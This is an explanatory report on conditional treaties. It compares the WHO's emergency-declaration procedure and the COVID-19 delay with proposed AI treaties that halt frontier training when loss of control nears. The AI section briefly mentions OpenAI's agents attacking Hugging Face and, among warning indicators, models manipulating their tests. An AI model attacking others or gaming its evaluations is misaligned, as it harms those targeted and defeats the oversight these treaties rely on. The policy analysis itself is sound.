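# International emergency triggers as precedents for conditional AI treaties

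## What is a trigger-activated treaty, and who proposes one for AI?

A trigger-activated treaty is an international agreement in which certain duties or powers take effect only when somebody finds that a stated condition exists. Most treaties bind from the start, as when a state that joins a ban on chemical weapons has to obey it from the day the ban takes effect. A state that joins a trigger-activated treaty promises in advance what it will do if the condition is met, and until then it carries on much as before. The rule that activates the duties is called the trigger, and the formal decision that the condition exists is called the determination.

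Several international bodies already work this way, at least in part. The World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a global health emergency when a disease threatens to spread across borders. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) receives and passes on the notice that a state must give when a nuclear accident may affect other countries. Fishing nations set catch limits through the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) after hearing their scientists' advice. The UN Security Council, which has fifteen members, five of them with a veto, can order sanctions or authorise force once it determines that there is a threat to the peace.

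Since 2024 a few researchers have proposed an AI treaty of the same kind. States would agree now to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems, but the halt would begin only when a named body finds that loss of control is too close. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

### The parts of a trigger

Suppose two states share a river. The upstream state has a dam, and the downstream state has a city whose levees overflow when the water at the city bridge reaches seven metres. The two sign a flood-warning pact whose trigger has five parts. The condition is a serious risk that the river will top the levees. The evidence is readings from a gauge at the bridge and the upstream state's rainfall records. The deciding body is a joint commission with one member from each state. The consequence is that the upstream state shuts its sluices, giving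 up the hydropower it would have sold, and the downstream state clears its low-lying streets. The ending is a rule that these duties lapse after seven days, or sooner if the water at the bridge stays below five metres for a full day.

Each part of the pact prevents a different problem. If the states never agreed on a gauge, the upstream state can dispute every reading. If they didn't specify when the shutdown ends, the upstream state's turbines stand idle until the downstream state agrees that the danger has passed, and it has no reason to agree quickly.

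The trigger level also has to allow for delay. Suppose the river becomes dangerous at seven metres and can rise by up to ten centimetres an hour, and shutting the sluices takes twelve hours to have any effect at the city. A trigger set at seven metres would then fire twelve hours too late. The right level is the danger level minus the most the river could rise during the delay, which is 7 − (0.1 × 12) = 5.8 metres. Calculating it requires knowing the fastest rate at which the river can rise.

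The choice of deciding body matters so much because the two states bear different costs. Suppose shutting the sluices costs the upstream state 2 million and a flood costs the downstream city 100 million. For the two states together, shutting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 2 in 100. But the upstream state pays the whole 2 million and suffers none of the flood damage, so if it decided alone, it would never find the condition met. The downstream state would find it met at even a slight risk of flooding, because a false alarm costs it almost nothing.

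The drafters of the pact could choose among three kinds of trigger. The first is a measured threshold, under which the sluices shut when the gauge passes 5.8 metres and no official has to agree. This is fast and hard to dispute, but the gauge measures only the water level, and a levee weakened by rabbit holes may fail at five metres. The second is an expert's determination, in which a duty hydrologist weighs the forecast, the soil and the state of the levees. The hydrologist can take the rabbit holes into account, but may face pressure from an employer, and two honest hydrologists may disagree. The third is a political vote by the commissioners. Governments are more likely to carry out a duty they have just voted for, but because each state has one commissioner, the upstream state can block every determination. Real institutions mix the three. ICCAT's scientists advise and its governments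 vote, while the WHO's Director-General hears a committee of outside experts and then decides alone.

### If-then commitments

The idea came to AI through company policy and national regulation. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) proposed policies that "automatically trigger" when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows, so that people who disagree about how fast AI will advance could accept the same rules. The paper also called for governments to be ready to halt development in response to worrying capabilities. It asked the major AI companies to make "if-then" commitments until such regulation exists, stating the specific safety measures they will take if specific red-line capabilities are found in their systems.

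Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. In its worked example, X is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Y is that the developer may release the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such coaching, and may store its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot secure the weights this well should not keep the model. Since practical tests only approximate the real danger, the commitment can include a buffer, so that the developer acts when tests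 suggest the capability is near.

The appeal of if-then commitments is largely political. Someone who expects the dangerous capability next year and someone who thinks it will never arrive can sign the same commitment, because the sceptic expects to do little beyond some testing. Companies have also adopted these commitments, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a key part of their published safety frameworks.

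Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, had already objected to leaving these decisions to AI companies. Under the voluntary policies they examined, the company judges the risk and chooses the remedy, nobody checks that it follows through, and it may drop the commitment if it worries about competitors. They also argued that waiting until a risk of extinction materialises before intervening does not work at all, an objection that would apply whoever judged the risk and chose the remedy.

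### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In November 2024, Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, extended the idea from companies to states in a *Time* article. He proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty with at least the United States and China as parties. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (March 2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten reviewed the treaty proposals of the previous two years and turned the proposal into a list of provisions. Both versions give the central judgement to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in Britain, the United States, Japan and elsewhere.

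| | Bengio and colleagues | Existential Risk Observatory, 2024 | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Red-line capabilities in a company's system | AI "too close" to loss of control | Unacceptable risk from a model above a compute threshold |
| Evidence | Capability tests, with large safety margins | The institutes' model evaluations | Tests with access to the model's inner workings, at intervals during development |
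| Deciding body | The company, under independent scrutiny | AI safety institutes | A network of AI safety institutes |
| Consequence | Safety measures that the company names in advance | A halt to potentially unsafe training in every signatory state | A pause in that model's development |
| Ending | Requirements relax if progress slows | No rule, though a lab may proceed if it shows a low enough risk | No rule |

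The compute threshold in the 2025 paper determines which models the institutes will examine, and whether a halt follows depends on what they find. The design therefore combines a measured threshold with an expert determination. The threshold is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that make up a model's training. Scholefield and colleagues leave the institutes to set the figure. The earlier proposals they reviewed start regulating anywhere from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

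"Unacceptable risk" has no figure either. As an illustration, Barten's article suggested that a lab could go on developing a general system if it showed a regulator that the risk of loss of control was below 0.002 per cent a year, which he gave as the accepted level for nuclear reactors. The 2025 paper cites a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goal for core damage of under 1 in 10,000 per year, or 0.01 per cent, which is five times as high. The difference hardly matters while nobody can calculate such risks for an AI model.

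More serious, I think any negotiator would notice, is a hole in the wording of the 2025 provisions.

The institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, and if they determine that it does pose one, states should make sure that its development pauses. If an institute's tests establish neither, development pauses if the developer has the burden of proof and continues if the institute has it. Scholefield and colleagues describe both camps. Luca Righetti wants tests that would unambiguously persuade politicians of a danger, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety. Because tests are still immature, they would probably be inconclusive for many frontier models, and the burden of proof would then decide whether the treaty pauses many models or almost none.

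The proposal is also unclear about who decides. The paper's abstract gives the network of institutes authority to pause development, but the provisions leave pausing to states. They also leave open whether one institute's finding is enough. Scholefield and colleagues point out that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction, so the others would have to accept its results. An American institute would then be testing American companies' models. China had no official institute when they wrote, although researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together performed some of the functions of one.

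The two versions of the treaty differ in what happens once the trigger is met. Under the 2024 version, every signatory halts potentially unsafe training on its territory. The 2025 version stops only the model that fails its audit, so a rival's similar model may continue until it fails one too. That could cause the treaty to fail, because restraint makes sense for the U.S. or China only if each is confident that the other is also constrained, as Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wrote after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. She proposes an earlier trigger. The two countries would agree in advance on warning indicators, including a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, growing attempts by models to manipulate their tests,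 and unusual jumps in computing use. If the indicators showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified development steps would slow or pause. These indicators are easier to observe than loss of control, but one researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that the more concrete a red line is, the further it drifts from the risk behind it.

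Neither version of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty has a rule for lifting a pause, and older treaties offer little guidance. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none with criteria for ending the treaty altogether. They mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early. Finke recommends a fixed-term treaty with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. During the term, a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development. Finke acknowledges that developers who expect no renewal can use the pause to prepare for rapid development once it ends.

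### A halt that does not wait

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction, has drafted an agreement whose limits would apply without waiting for a trigger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a level that training for some existing models has already exceeded. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. States would have 120 days to move every sizeable cluster of AI chips into declared facilities.

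They give several reasons for not waiting. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous capabilities, so choosing a trigger level that leaves enough time to act is guesswork. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to police its use as well as stop further training, and policing use takes far more intrusive controls. Waiting also gives chips time to spread and makes secret state facilities more likely.

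Even so, the draft contains a trigger, which it specifies more fully than the conditional treaty does. If monitoring of a permitted run finds "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agreement's technical body can order a pause of that run, or of a whole class of runs, until it deems them safe to continue. This condition is as loose as "unacceptable risk", but the draft names a single body to apply it, lets the pause extend beyond one model, and says when the pause ends. The United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, so either could cancel the order.

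The two designs differ most when the great powers disagree. Under the conditional treaty, training continues if they disagree about whether the danger is close. Under the institute's draft, policy changes need consensus between Washington and Beijing, so the ban stays in force if they disagree about whether AI has become safe. People who think a wrongly timed start is the worse mistake will prefer the ban, while those who doubt the danger, or put a high value on what AI could do in the meantime, will prefer the trigger. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their draft does not exist.

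In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a second unconditional design, a pause of about ten years. It would be enforced by making only chips that can run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones, as two of the researchers explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Governments have so far adopted neither kind of halt. The White House accord that six American companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, and none of the four commitments described in Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* depends on a finding that a danger has arrived.

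## How does the WHO declare a global health emergency?

The WHO's trigger is part of the International Health Regulations (IHR), binding rules on health dangers that could cross borders. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the WHO's member states, rewrote them in 2005, after the 2003 SARS epidemic showed that the old rules coped badly with a new disease. A state must now report any event that might spread disease abroad, and the WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern, or PHEIC. Directors-General have declared PHEICs for diseases from pandemic influenza in 2009 to Ebola in May 2026. The current procedure comes from the annex to the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024).

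### From a hospital ward to Geneva

Suppose a hospital admits nine patients with a pneumonia that no laboratory can identify. Two are nurses at the hospital, and another flew in from abroad two weeks ago. The hospital alerts the health ministry, which must be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours.

A few diseases need no assessment. One case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus or a new subtype of human influenza goes straight to the WHO. For other events the ministry uses Annex 2 of the regulations, which consists of four questions:

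1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the state must notify the WHO. Sub-questions and non-binding examples help the ministry answer. Infections among health staff point to a serious impact, an unknown cause makes an event unusual, and a patient's recent foreign travel suggests a risk of international spread, so the answer to three of the questions is already yes in the port city's case. Requests for information from foreign journalists would make the fourth answer yes as well.

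Much milder events also qualify. Suppose a dairy has exported cheese contaminated with a common strain of listeria, and a few customers in two countries fall ill. The first two answers are no, because the impact is small and the illness is familiar. The third is yes because the cheese is carrying the bacterium across borders, and the fourth is yes because contaminated food exports count towards it. The government therefore has to notify the WHO, even though the event is clearly not a global emergency. A low bar makes sense at this stage because notifying the WHO doesn't commit anyone to a conclusion about the event.

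Under Article 6, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing the information, through a national office that the WHO can reach at any time. It must then keep sending the information it has, including laboratory results and case and death counts. The 24 hours start at the assessment, not the first case, so a ministry that is slow to assess also has a later deadline.

Governments have a motive to delay notifying the WHO, because a notification can lead to the travel and trade restrictions covered by the fourth question. Article 9 therefore lets the WHO act on reports from other sources, such as the press or doctors. Other governments must also tell the WHO, as far as practicable within 24 hours, when they find evidence of infected people or contaminated goods crossing borders.

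Before the WHO acts on such a report, it has to ask the state concerned to verify it. Under Article 10, the state has 24 hours to reply or acknowledge the request and to provide the available information. The WHO can offer to help assess the outbreak, including by sending experts, but it can't send them without the state's consent. If the state declines the offer and the risk is large enough, the WHO should share what it knows with other states, taking the declining state's views into account.

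### What the definition covers

A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is "an extraordinary event" that meets two further tests. The Director-General must find that it puts people's health in other states at risk because disease could cross borders, and that it could "potentially" need governments to coordinate their response.

The regulations do not define "extraordinary". Seasonal influenza spreads worldwide and kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, but health services expect it and plan for it. A new virus with the same death toll would be extraordinary. The Director-General has to use judgement for cases between these two.

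Risk to other states means a likelihood of harm, so the disease doesn't need to have spread abroad. The port city's pneumonia could qualify even if all nine patients were still in one ward. An earthquake that killed 50,000 people could not qualify, because injuries don't spread. "Disease" covers any illness that could significantly harm people, whatever its source, so a chemical leak or a radioactive release might also count. If a notification concerns radiation, the WHO must immediately pass it to the IAEA.

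The last element does little work. Almost any extraordinary outbreak that threatens other countries could "potentially" need a coordinated response.

The definition of a PHEIC does not mention the death rate or the number of cases. The Director-General must consider the risk to human health, but there is no minimum, and a fairly mild disease can qualify if it is new and spreading. In the terms of the flood-warning pact, the trigger is an expert's judgment rather than a gauge reading. The regulations can therefore cover a disease that nobody has seen before, but it is hard to show that a declaration came too late, because no threshold was crossed on a particular day.

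### Who decides

Article 12 has two routes to the Director-General's decision, and they differ according to whether the affected state agrees.

A Director-General who thinks that a PHEIC is occurring must first consult the state where the event arose. If the two agree, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee, a group of outside experts, what to recommend to governments. If they don't agree within 48 hours, the Director-General follows Article 49, under which the committee gives its views and the Director-General makes "the final determination". In both cases the Director-General must also consider the information from the state, the Annex 2 questions, the scientific evidence and the committee's advice. The affected state therefore gets a hearing and two days to argue its case, but it can't veto the declaration.

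The Director-General also has considerable control over the committee. The Director-General sets its agenda and picks its members from a roster of experts, to which each state party can have one person appointed. At least one member should be an expert nominated by the affected state. That state may present its case to the committee but may not ask for a postponement to do so. The members elect their own chair and write a brief summary report.

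The regulations contain no voting rule for the Emergency Committee. The Review Committee, a separate expert body that advises on longer-term matters, decides by majority, and dissenting members may publish their reasons. When the Emergency Committee is divided, the public gets a summary, the list of members and the Director-General's conclusion.

Most of the steps have a time limit, but the decision does not:

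| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Assess an urgent report | National health authority | 48 hours |
| Notify the WHO | Affected state | 24 hours after the assessment |
| Answer a request for verification | Affected state | 24 hours |
| Try to agree that there is a PHEIC | Director-General and affected state | 48 hours |
| Convene the Emergency Committee and decide | Director-General | None |

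If a state used all its time on the first two steps and then disagreed with the Director-General, it would account for five days of delay. The WHO would be responsible for any further delay, since it has no deadline for assessing the event, calling the committee or reaching a decision.

Leaving the decision to one official, the Director-General, means that nobody has to assemble a majority of governments and everybody knows who is responsible. But the member states elect the Director-General and fund the WHO, so a Director-General who declares an emergency in a powerful country risks antagonizing an employer. The Emergency Committee gives some protection, because its advice becomes public and a Director-General who departs from it has to explain why.

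### What a declaration changes

After declaring a PHEIC, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, which the World Health Assembly defined as "non-binding advice". These can range from no specific measures, through medical examinations, contact tracing and quarantine, to refusing entry to people suspected of carrying the disease. The Director-General must avoid recommending measures that restrict traffic or intrude on people more than reasonable alternatives would.

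A declaration also lets the WHO make a state's notification generally available to other governments. Without one, it can't do so unless, for instance, it has confirmed international spread or finds that control measures are likely to fail. Since the 2024 amendments, the WHO must also work to remove barriers to the supply of vaccines, medicines and tests during a PHEIC, and publish assessments of what is needed and what is available.

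Most of these new duties fall on the WHO, and those on governments are weak. States "should" support the WHO's response when it asks, to the extent possible, and they undertake to help one another "subject to applicable law and available resources". A government does not break any rule by ignoring the temporary recommendations.

Governments may also go further than the WHO advises. Article 43 allows extra measures that protect health at least as well as the WHO's recommendations, as long as they rest on scientific principles and available evidence and restrict traffic no more than necessary. If a measure significantly interferes with traffic, which generally means turning away people or goods or delaying them for more than 24 hours, the government must give the WHO its reasons within 48 hours, unless a recommendation already covers the measure. It must also review the measure within three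 months. If a government closes its border to the port city, the WHO can ask it to reconsider but can't make it reopen. A country that suffers from the measure can ask for consultations.

No article provides for sanctions. States that disagree over the rules are to negotiate or seek mediation, and may take the dispute to the Director-General if both agree. Arbitration binds only states that have accepted it in advance. In 2024 the Assembly set up a committee of all the parties to oversee how the rules work, and required it to be "non-punitive". The United States and the European Union had wanted something closer to a compliance body.

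Temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them, for up to three months at a time. They can't continue past the second World Health Assembly after the determination. Because the Assembly meets each May, they can last about two years for an emergency declared in June but little more than one for an emergency declared in April. The PHEIC itself has no expiry date and ends when the Director-General, after consulting the affected states and the Emergency Committee, decides that the event no longer meets the definition. An affected state can propose ending the PHEIC but can't require the Director-General to end it. Polio has been a PHEIC since 2014 through repeated renewals.

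Article 16 allows the WHO to issue standing recommendations for risks that persist. These are also non-binding, but they do not require an emergency. The Director-General consults the Review Committee and submits the recommendations to the next Assembly. They suit a disease that has become a permanent problem, for which routine advice would otherwise need renewing every three months.

### A level above the PHEIC

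Until 2025, the only formal alert under Article 12 was a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The WHO had no lower level for an outbreak that worried it but fell short of a PHEIC, and it used the same label whether an outbreak threatened a few neighbouring states or was overwhelming hospitals on every continent. In January 2020, some members of the Emergency Committee on COVID-19 cited this all-or-nothing choice as a reason to wait before declaring a PHEIC.

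States considered adding an "early action alert" below the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which would have let the WHO make recommendations about events that were not yet emergencies. They rejected it and instead added a level above the PHEIC, called a pandemic emergency. This addresses the complaint that the worst outbreaks had no label of their own, but it would not have helped a committee that was hesitating over whether to declare a PHEIC.

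A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC that a communicable disease has caused and that meets four further conditions:

- It has, or is at high risk of having, wide geographical spread to and within several states.
- It exceeds, or is at high risk of exceeding, the capacity of their health systems to respond.
- It causes, or is at high risk of causing, substantial social or economic disruption, which includes disruption to travel and trade.
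- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves whole governments and whole societies.

All four conditions must hold. Three of them include the words "at high risk", so the Director-General may act before hospitals fill up, but a high risk is hard to establish early. With nine patients in one ward, the Director-General could plausibly claim a risk to other countries, but would find it much harder to claim a high risk that health systems in several countries will fail. The fourth condition describes the response the outbreak needs, so it depends partly on what the Director-General thinks governments ought to do.

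The Director-General declares a pandemic emergency through the same procedure as a PHEIC. After determining that an event is a PHEIC, the Director-General must also determine whether it is a pandemic emergency. If it is not, a government looking for a reason to do little might point out that the outbreak is "only" a PHEIC.

A pandemic emergency also has the same legal consequences as any other PHEIC. The provisions on recommendations, information and supplies all apply to a PHEIC "including a pandemic emergency", and none is reserved for pandemic emergencies. South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries based in Geneva, concluded that the amendments give the WHO no new powers and that the hard part now is carrying them out.

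### Eleven rejections and a departure

The Assembly adopted the amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024, the last day of its session, after negotiations had nearly collapsed. Like all changes to the regulations, they bind every party that does not object in time. The Director-General notified governments on 19 September 2024. They had ten months to reject the changes, which took effect on 19 September 2025.

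Eleven of the 196 parties rejected the amendments. Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines did so because they need their parliaments' approval before accepting new international obligations, and they can withdraw the rejection once they have it. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have had political reasons, chiefly concern about national sovereignty. Three others, Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia, had refused a 2022 change that shortened the deadlines, so they kept the old two-year period and the amendments were not due to take effect for them until 19 September 2026. The new text therefore applied to 182 parties in its first year, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*.

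An opt-out rule is usually a good way to get wide participation quickly, because states that do nothing are bound. Here the states had shortened the deadline to move faster, and seven governments that might well have accepted the amendments had to reject them because ten months was too short for their parliaments. If the Director-General now declares a pandemic emergency, it will still count as a PHEIC for these states, but they have not accepted the new level of alert.

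The American rejection is surprising because the United States began the process in January 2022, when it submitted a broad package of amendments to strengthen the regulations. In July 2025, a day before the deadline, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, rejected the resulting amendments. They argued that the amendments infringed American sovereignty, were vague, and could let the WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions. Kennedy added that they could lead to propaganda and censorship.

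The text contradicts the claim about lockdowns, since every recommendation remains advice. The claim about censorship has slightly more basis. The amended Annex 1 requires each state to build capacities that include "addressing misinformation and disinformation". Each state decides how to do that, and the WHO gets no authority over what anybody publishes, but American politicians could reasonably dislike the duty.

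The United States has since left the WHO. Trump gave notice on his first day back in office, and the US considers its exit effective from 22 January 2026. Prothom Alo's *US withdraws from the World Health Organization* quoted a senior official who ruled out rejoining or taking part as an observer. The WHO said that the US had not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025, about $260 million. According to Lawrence Gostin, a health law scholar at Georgetown University, American law requires payment before departure. The State Department disputes that payment is a condition.

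The WHO held that the withdrawal would be complete only once the United States had paid, according to Gazeta.Ru's *ВОЗ рассмотрит выход США из организации в мае* (2026), which cited the Russian news agency TASS. The WHO's executive board discussed the withdrawal in February 2026, but nearly all its members declined to comment, and the board left the question to the Assembly that May without a draft decision. The board also recommended that the Assembly recognise Argentina's departure from 17 March.

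Whatever its legal status, the United States has in practice left the WHO, ending its funding and its participation in committees and technical groups. States outside the WHO can be parties to the IHR, but the regulations have no clause about a member that leaves, so it is debatable whether the older version still binds the United States.

The reasons for leaving are also hard to reconcile with the reasons for rejecting the amendments. According to The Independent's *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization*, Trump's order accused the WHO of mishandling COVID-19 and of failing to show independence from the political influence of its member states. In rejecting the amendments, the United States accused the WHO of threatening those states' independence. Someone could hold both views only by wanting a Director-General who is free to sound the alarm but has no power to make anyone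 respond, which is close to what the regulations already provide.

The US departure also weakens the trigger because the WHO needs staff to collect outbreak reports and press governments to verify them. The United States supplied about 18 per cent of the WHO's funding, and the WHO planned to cut around a quarter of its staff by the middle of 2026. American officials told The Independent that they had not yet settled how to replace the outbreak data that other countries used to share through the WHO.

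### The Pandemic Agreement

The new level was also meant to apply in a second treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted in May 2025 to improve how countries prevent, prepare for and respond to pandemics. The agreement uses the IHR's definition of a pandemic emergency and has no separate procedure for deciding that a pandemic has begun. The Director-General's determination under Article 12 of the IHR will automatically have legal effects for the agreement's parties.

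The most concrete of these effects is on supplies. Manufacturers that join the agreement's system for sharing pathogens and benefits would sign contracts with the WHO in advance. In a pandemic emergency, they would give it rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of their current production of vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease, including at least 10 per cent of production as a donation. One official's determination would then place an obligation on companies, which a PHEIC has never done.

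None of this is in force, because states can't sign or ratify the agreement until they have finished its annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Under the annex, governments would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return would get a fair share of the products that companies develop from them. The negotiators missed their first deadline, the Assembly of May 2026. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* carried the WHO's announcement that they needed longer.

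Member states disagree about how to ensure that countries sharing pathogen data get benefits in return. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported after the July session that developed countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. But if nobody knows which companies have downloaded a sequence, nobody can hold them to a promise to share the vaccine. Developing countries would be handing over their data with no guarantee of getting anything back. The argument for anonymous access is that making scientists register and sign a contract before they see a sequence may delay their work, which the system is meant to speed up.

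They also have to settle which pathogens the annex covers. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for Third World Network, an advocacy group that sides with developing countries, reports that the draft before the September session covered any pathogen with the potential both for sustained transmission in humans and to cause a pandemic emergency. A pandemic emergency can itself be based on a high risk of spread and disruption, so a pathogen could meet the second condition by having the potential to create such a risk. A government could argue for some time about whether a pathogen qualified before sending a sample.

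States now aim to finalize the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) by the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The agreement then needs sixty ratifications. Until it takes effect, declaring a pandemic emergency will give the Director-General the same legal powers as declaring a public health emergency of international concern.

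## Why was COVID-19 not declared an emergency until 30 January 2020?

The WHO learned of an unexplained pneumonia in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Its Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) thirty days later. The Emergency Committee's hesitation accounts for eight of those days, and for most of the others the WHO was waiting for evidence from China that the virus passed between people. After the declaration, most governments waited nearly six more weeks before doing much about the virus.

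### From the first reports to the declaration

Doctors in Wuhan noticed the disease quickly. On 24 December some of them sent a sample from a patient who wasn't responding to treatment to a private laboratory, and on 30 December the city's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia cases linked to a seafood market. A Chinese business publication reported one of the notices on the morning of 31 December. The news reached the WHO that day by three routes, none of which was a notification from China's national government, according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), a review that the World Health Assembly had requested. Health officials in Taiwan saw the press reports and emailed the WHO. A disease-monitoring website carried a machine translation, which the WHO's monitoring system picked up. The WHO's office in China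 read a public bulletin in which the Wuhan commission described 27 cases.

The WHO asked China for more information on 1 January and made a formal request for verification on 3 January. Chinese officials answered that day with details of 44 cases, meeting the 24-hour deadline that the formal request had started. The WHO alerted all governments on 5 January.

Other countries could not build a test without the virus's genetic sequence. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole genome by 2 January, and a Shanghai laboratory sent a complete sequence to an open database on 5 January, which was not published until 11 January. The Associated Press, which obtained recordings of internal WHO meetings, reported in June 2020 that Chinese government laboratories had held back their sequences until the Shanghai team's appeared. On the recordings, WHO officials complained that China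 was not giving them the patient data they needed, though they were publicly praising its openness, partly in the hope of getting more data.

Evidence that people were infecting each other also came late. In December, a Wuhan woman who had been to the seafood market fell ill, and so did her husband and son, who had not been there. On 14 January the WHO was still repeating a Chinese finding of "no clear evidence" of human-to-human transmission. Chinese experts confirmed it on national television on 20 January and said that health workers had caught the virus. The first WHO mission reached Wuhan the same day, five days after China agreed to the visit.

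The table gives the counts the WHO had at each step. UNOG, the UN's Geneva office, recorded the figure for 21 January, and the figures for 28 January come from the WHO's daily situation report.

| Date (2020) | Event | Cases in China | Cases elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January | China answers the request for verification | 44 | None |
| 11 January | The genome becomes public | 41, confirmed by a new test | None |
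| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first exported case | 41 | 1 |
| 21 January | The WHO announces a committee meeting | 278, including those abroad | A few, in 3 countries |
| 23 January | The committee advises against a PHEIC for the second time | 557 | A few, in at least 4 countries |
| 28 January | Tedros meets President Xi Jinping in Beijing | About 4,500 | 56, in 14 countries |
| 30 January | Tedros declares a PHEIC | 7,711 | 83, in 18 countries |

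Reported cases in China rose almost fourteenfold in the last week before the declaration, but the virus was not spreading that fast. Mike Ryan, the WHO's head of emergencies, had pointed out on 22 January that many newly reported patients might have fallen ill days or weeks earlier, and that better surveillance was only now finding them. By the same reasoning, the true number of cases on 23 January must have been far above the 557 reported.

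### A tied committee

The committee met by teleconference for four and a half hours on 22 January. When a reporter asked whether the members had tied, the chair, Didier Houssin, answered "50, 50, even", according to Rev's *World Health Organization Coronavirus Update Transcript* (2020). The regulations have no rule for interpreting a tie, and the result was recorded as advice against a declaration. Tedros could have declared a PHEIC anyway, but after the Chinese authorities announced that they were shutting down Wuhan's public transport, he asked the members to meet again the next day.

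The Emergency Committee reached the same conclusion on 23 January. Houssin said half of its members wanted a declaration because of the rising number of cases and the way the outbreak was developing, according to Down To Earth's *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'* (2020). The other half thought it was too early, because there were few cases outside China and they believed the Chinese authorities were on the right track. Tedros told reporters that the outbreak was "an emergency in China" but had "not yet become a global health emergency".

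### Testing the reasons for waiting

Few cases had been exported. On 22 January Maria Van Kerkhove, a WHO epidemiologist, said that the WHO had seen none of the exported patients infect anyone else. But the definition of a PHEIC concerns the risk of spread, and even three exported cases were enough to estimate that risk. On 17 January Imai and colleagues, at Imperial College London, used them to estimate the size of the outbreak in Wuhan. About 3,300 people a day flew abroad from the city's airport, which served some 19 million people, and an infected person would typically go about ten days before falling ill and being detected. Any one infected resident therefore had a chance of about 3,300 × 10 ÷ 19 million, or 1 in 575, of being detected abroad. Three such patients implied roughly 1,700 infected people in Wuhan. The estimate ranged from about 400 to 4,500, and even the bottom of that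 range was about ten times the number of cases China had confirmed.

The WHO's leaders acknowledged the risk. In its summary of the meeting, the WHO (2020) told governments to expect exported cases in any country. Ravelo (2020) reported in *Novel coronavirus outbreak 'not yet' a global health emergency* that, on the day Tedros declined to declare an emergency, he described the risk as very high in China, regionally and globally. A very high global risk from a new virus is close to the definition of a PHEIC. Tedros seems to have been waiting for the harm itself to become global.

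The doubts about severity were reasonable, because little was known. Seventeen of the 557 confirmed patients had died, about 3 per cent, compared with nearly 10 per cent of known SARS cases. Ryan warned that finding more mild cases would lower the figure and that deaths among patients still in hospital would raise it. However, the definition has no minimum death rate, and a quarter of the confirmed patients were severely ill. A milder disease can also kill more people if it infects more of them. At a death rate of 3 per cent, about 26,000 cases of the new virus would cause as many deaths as SARS, which killed 774 people. The new virus had killed more than that by 9 February.

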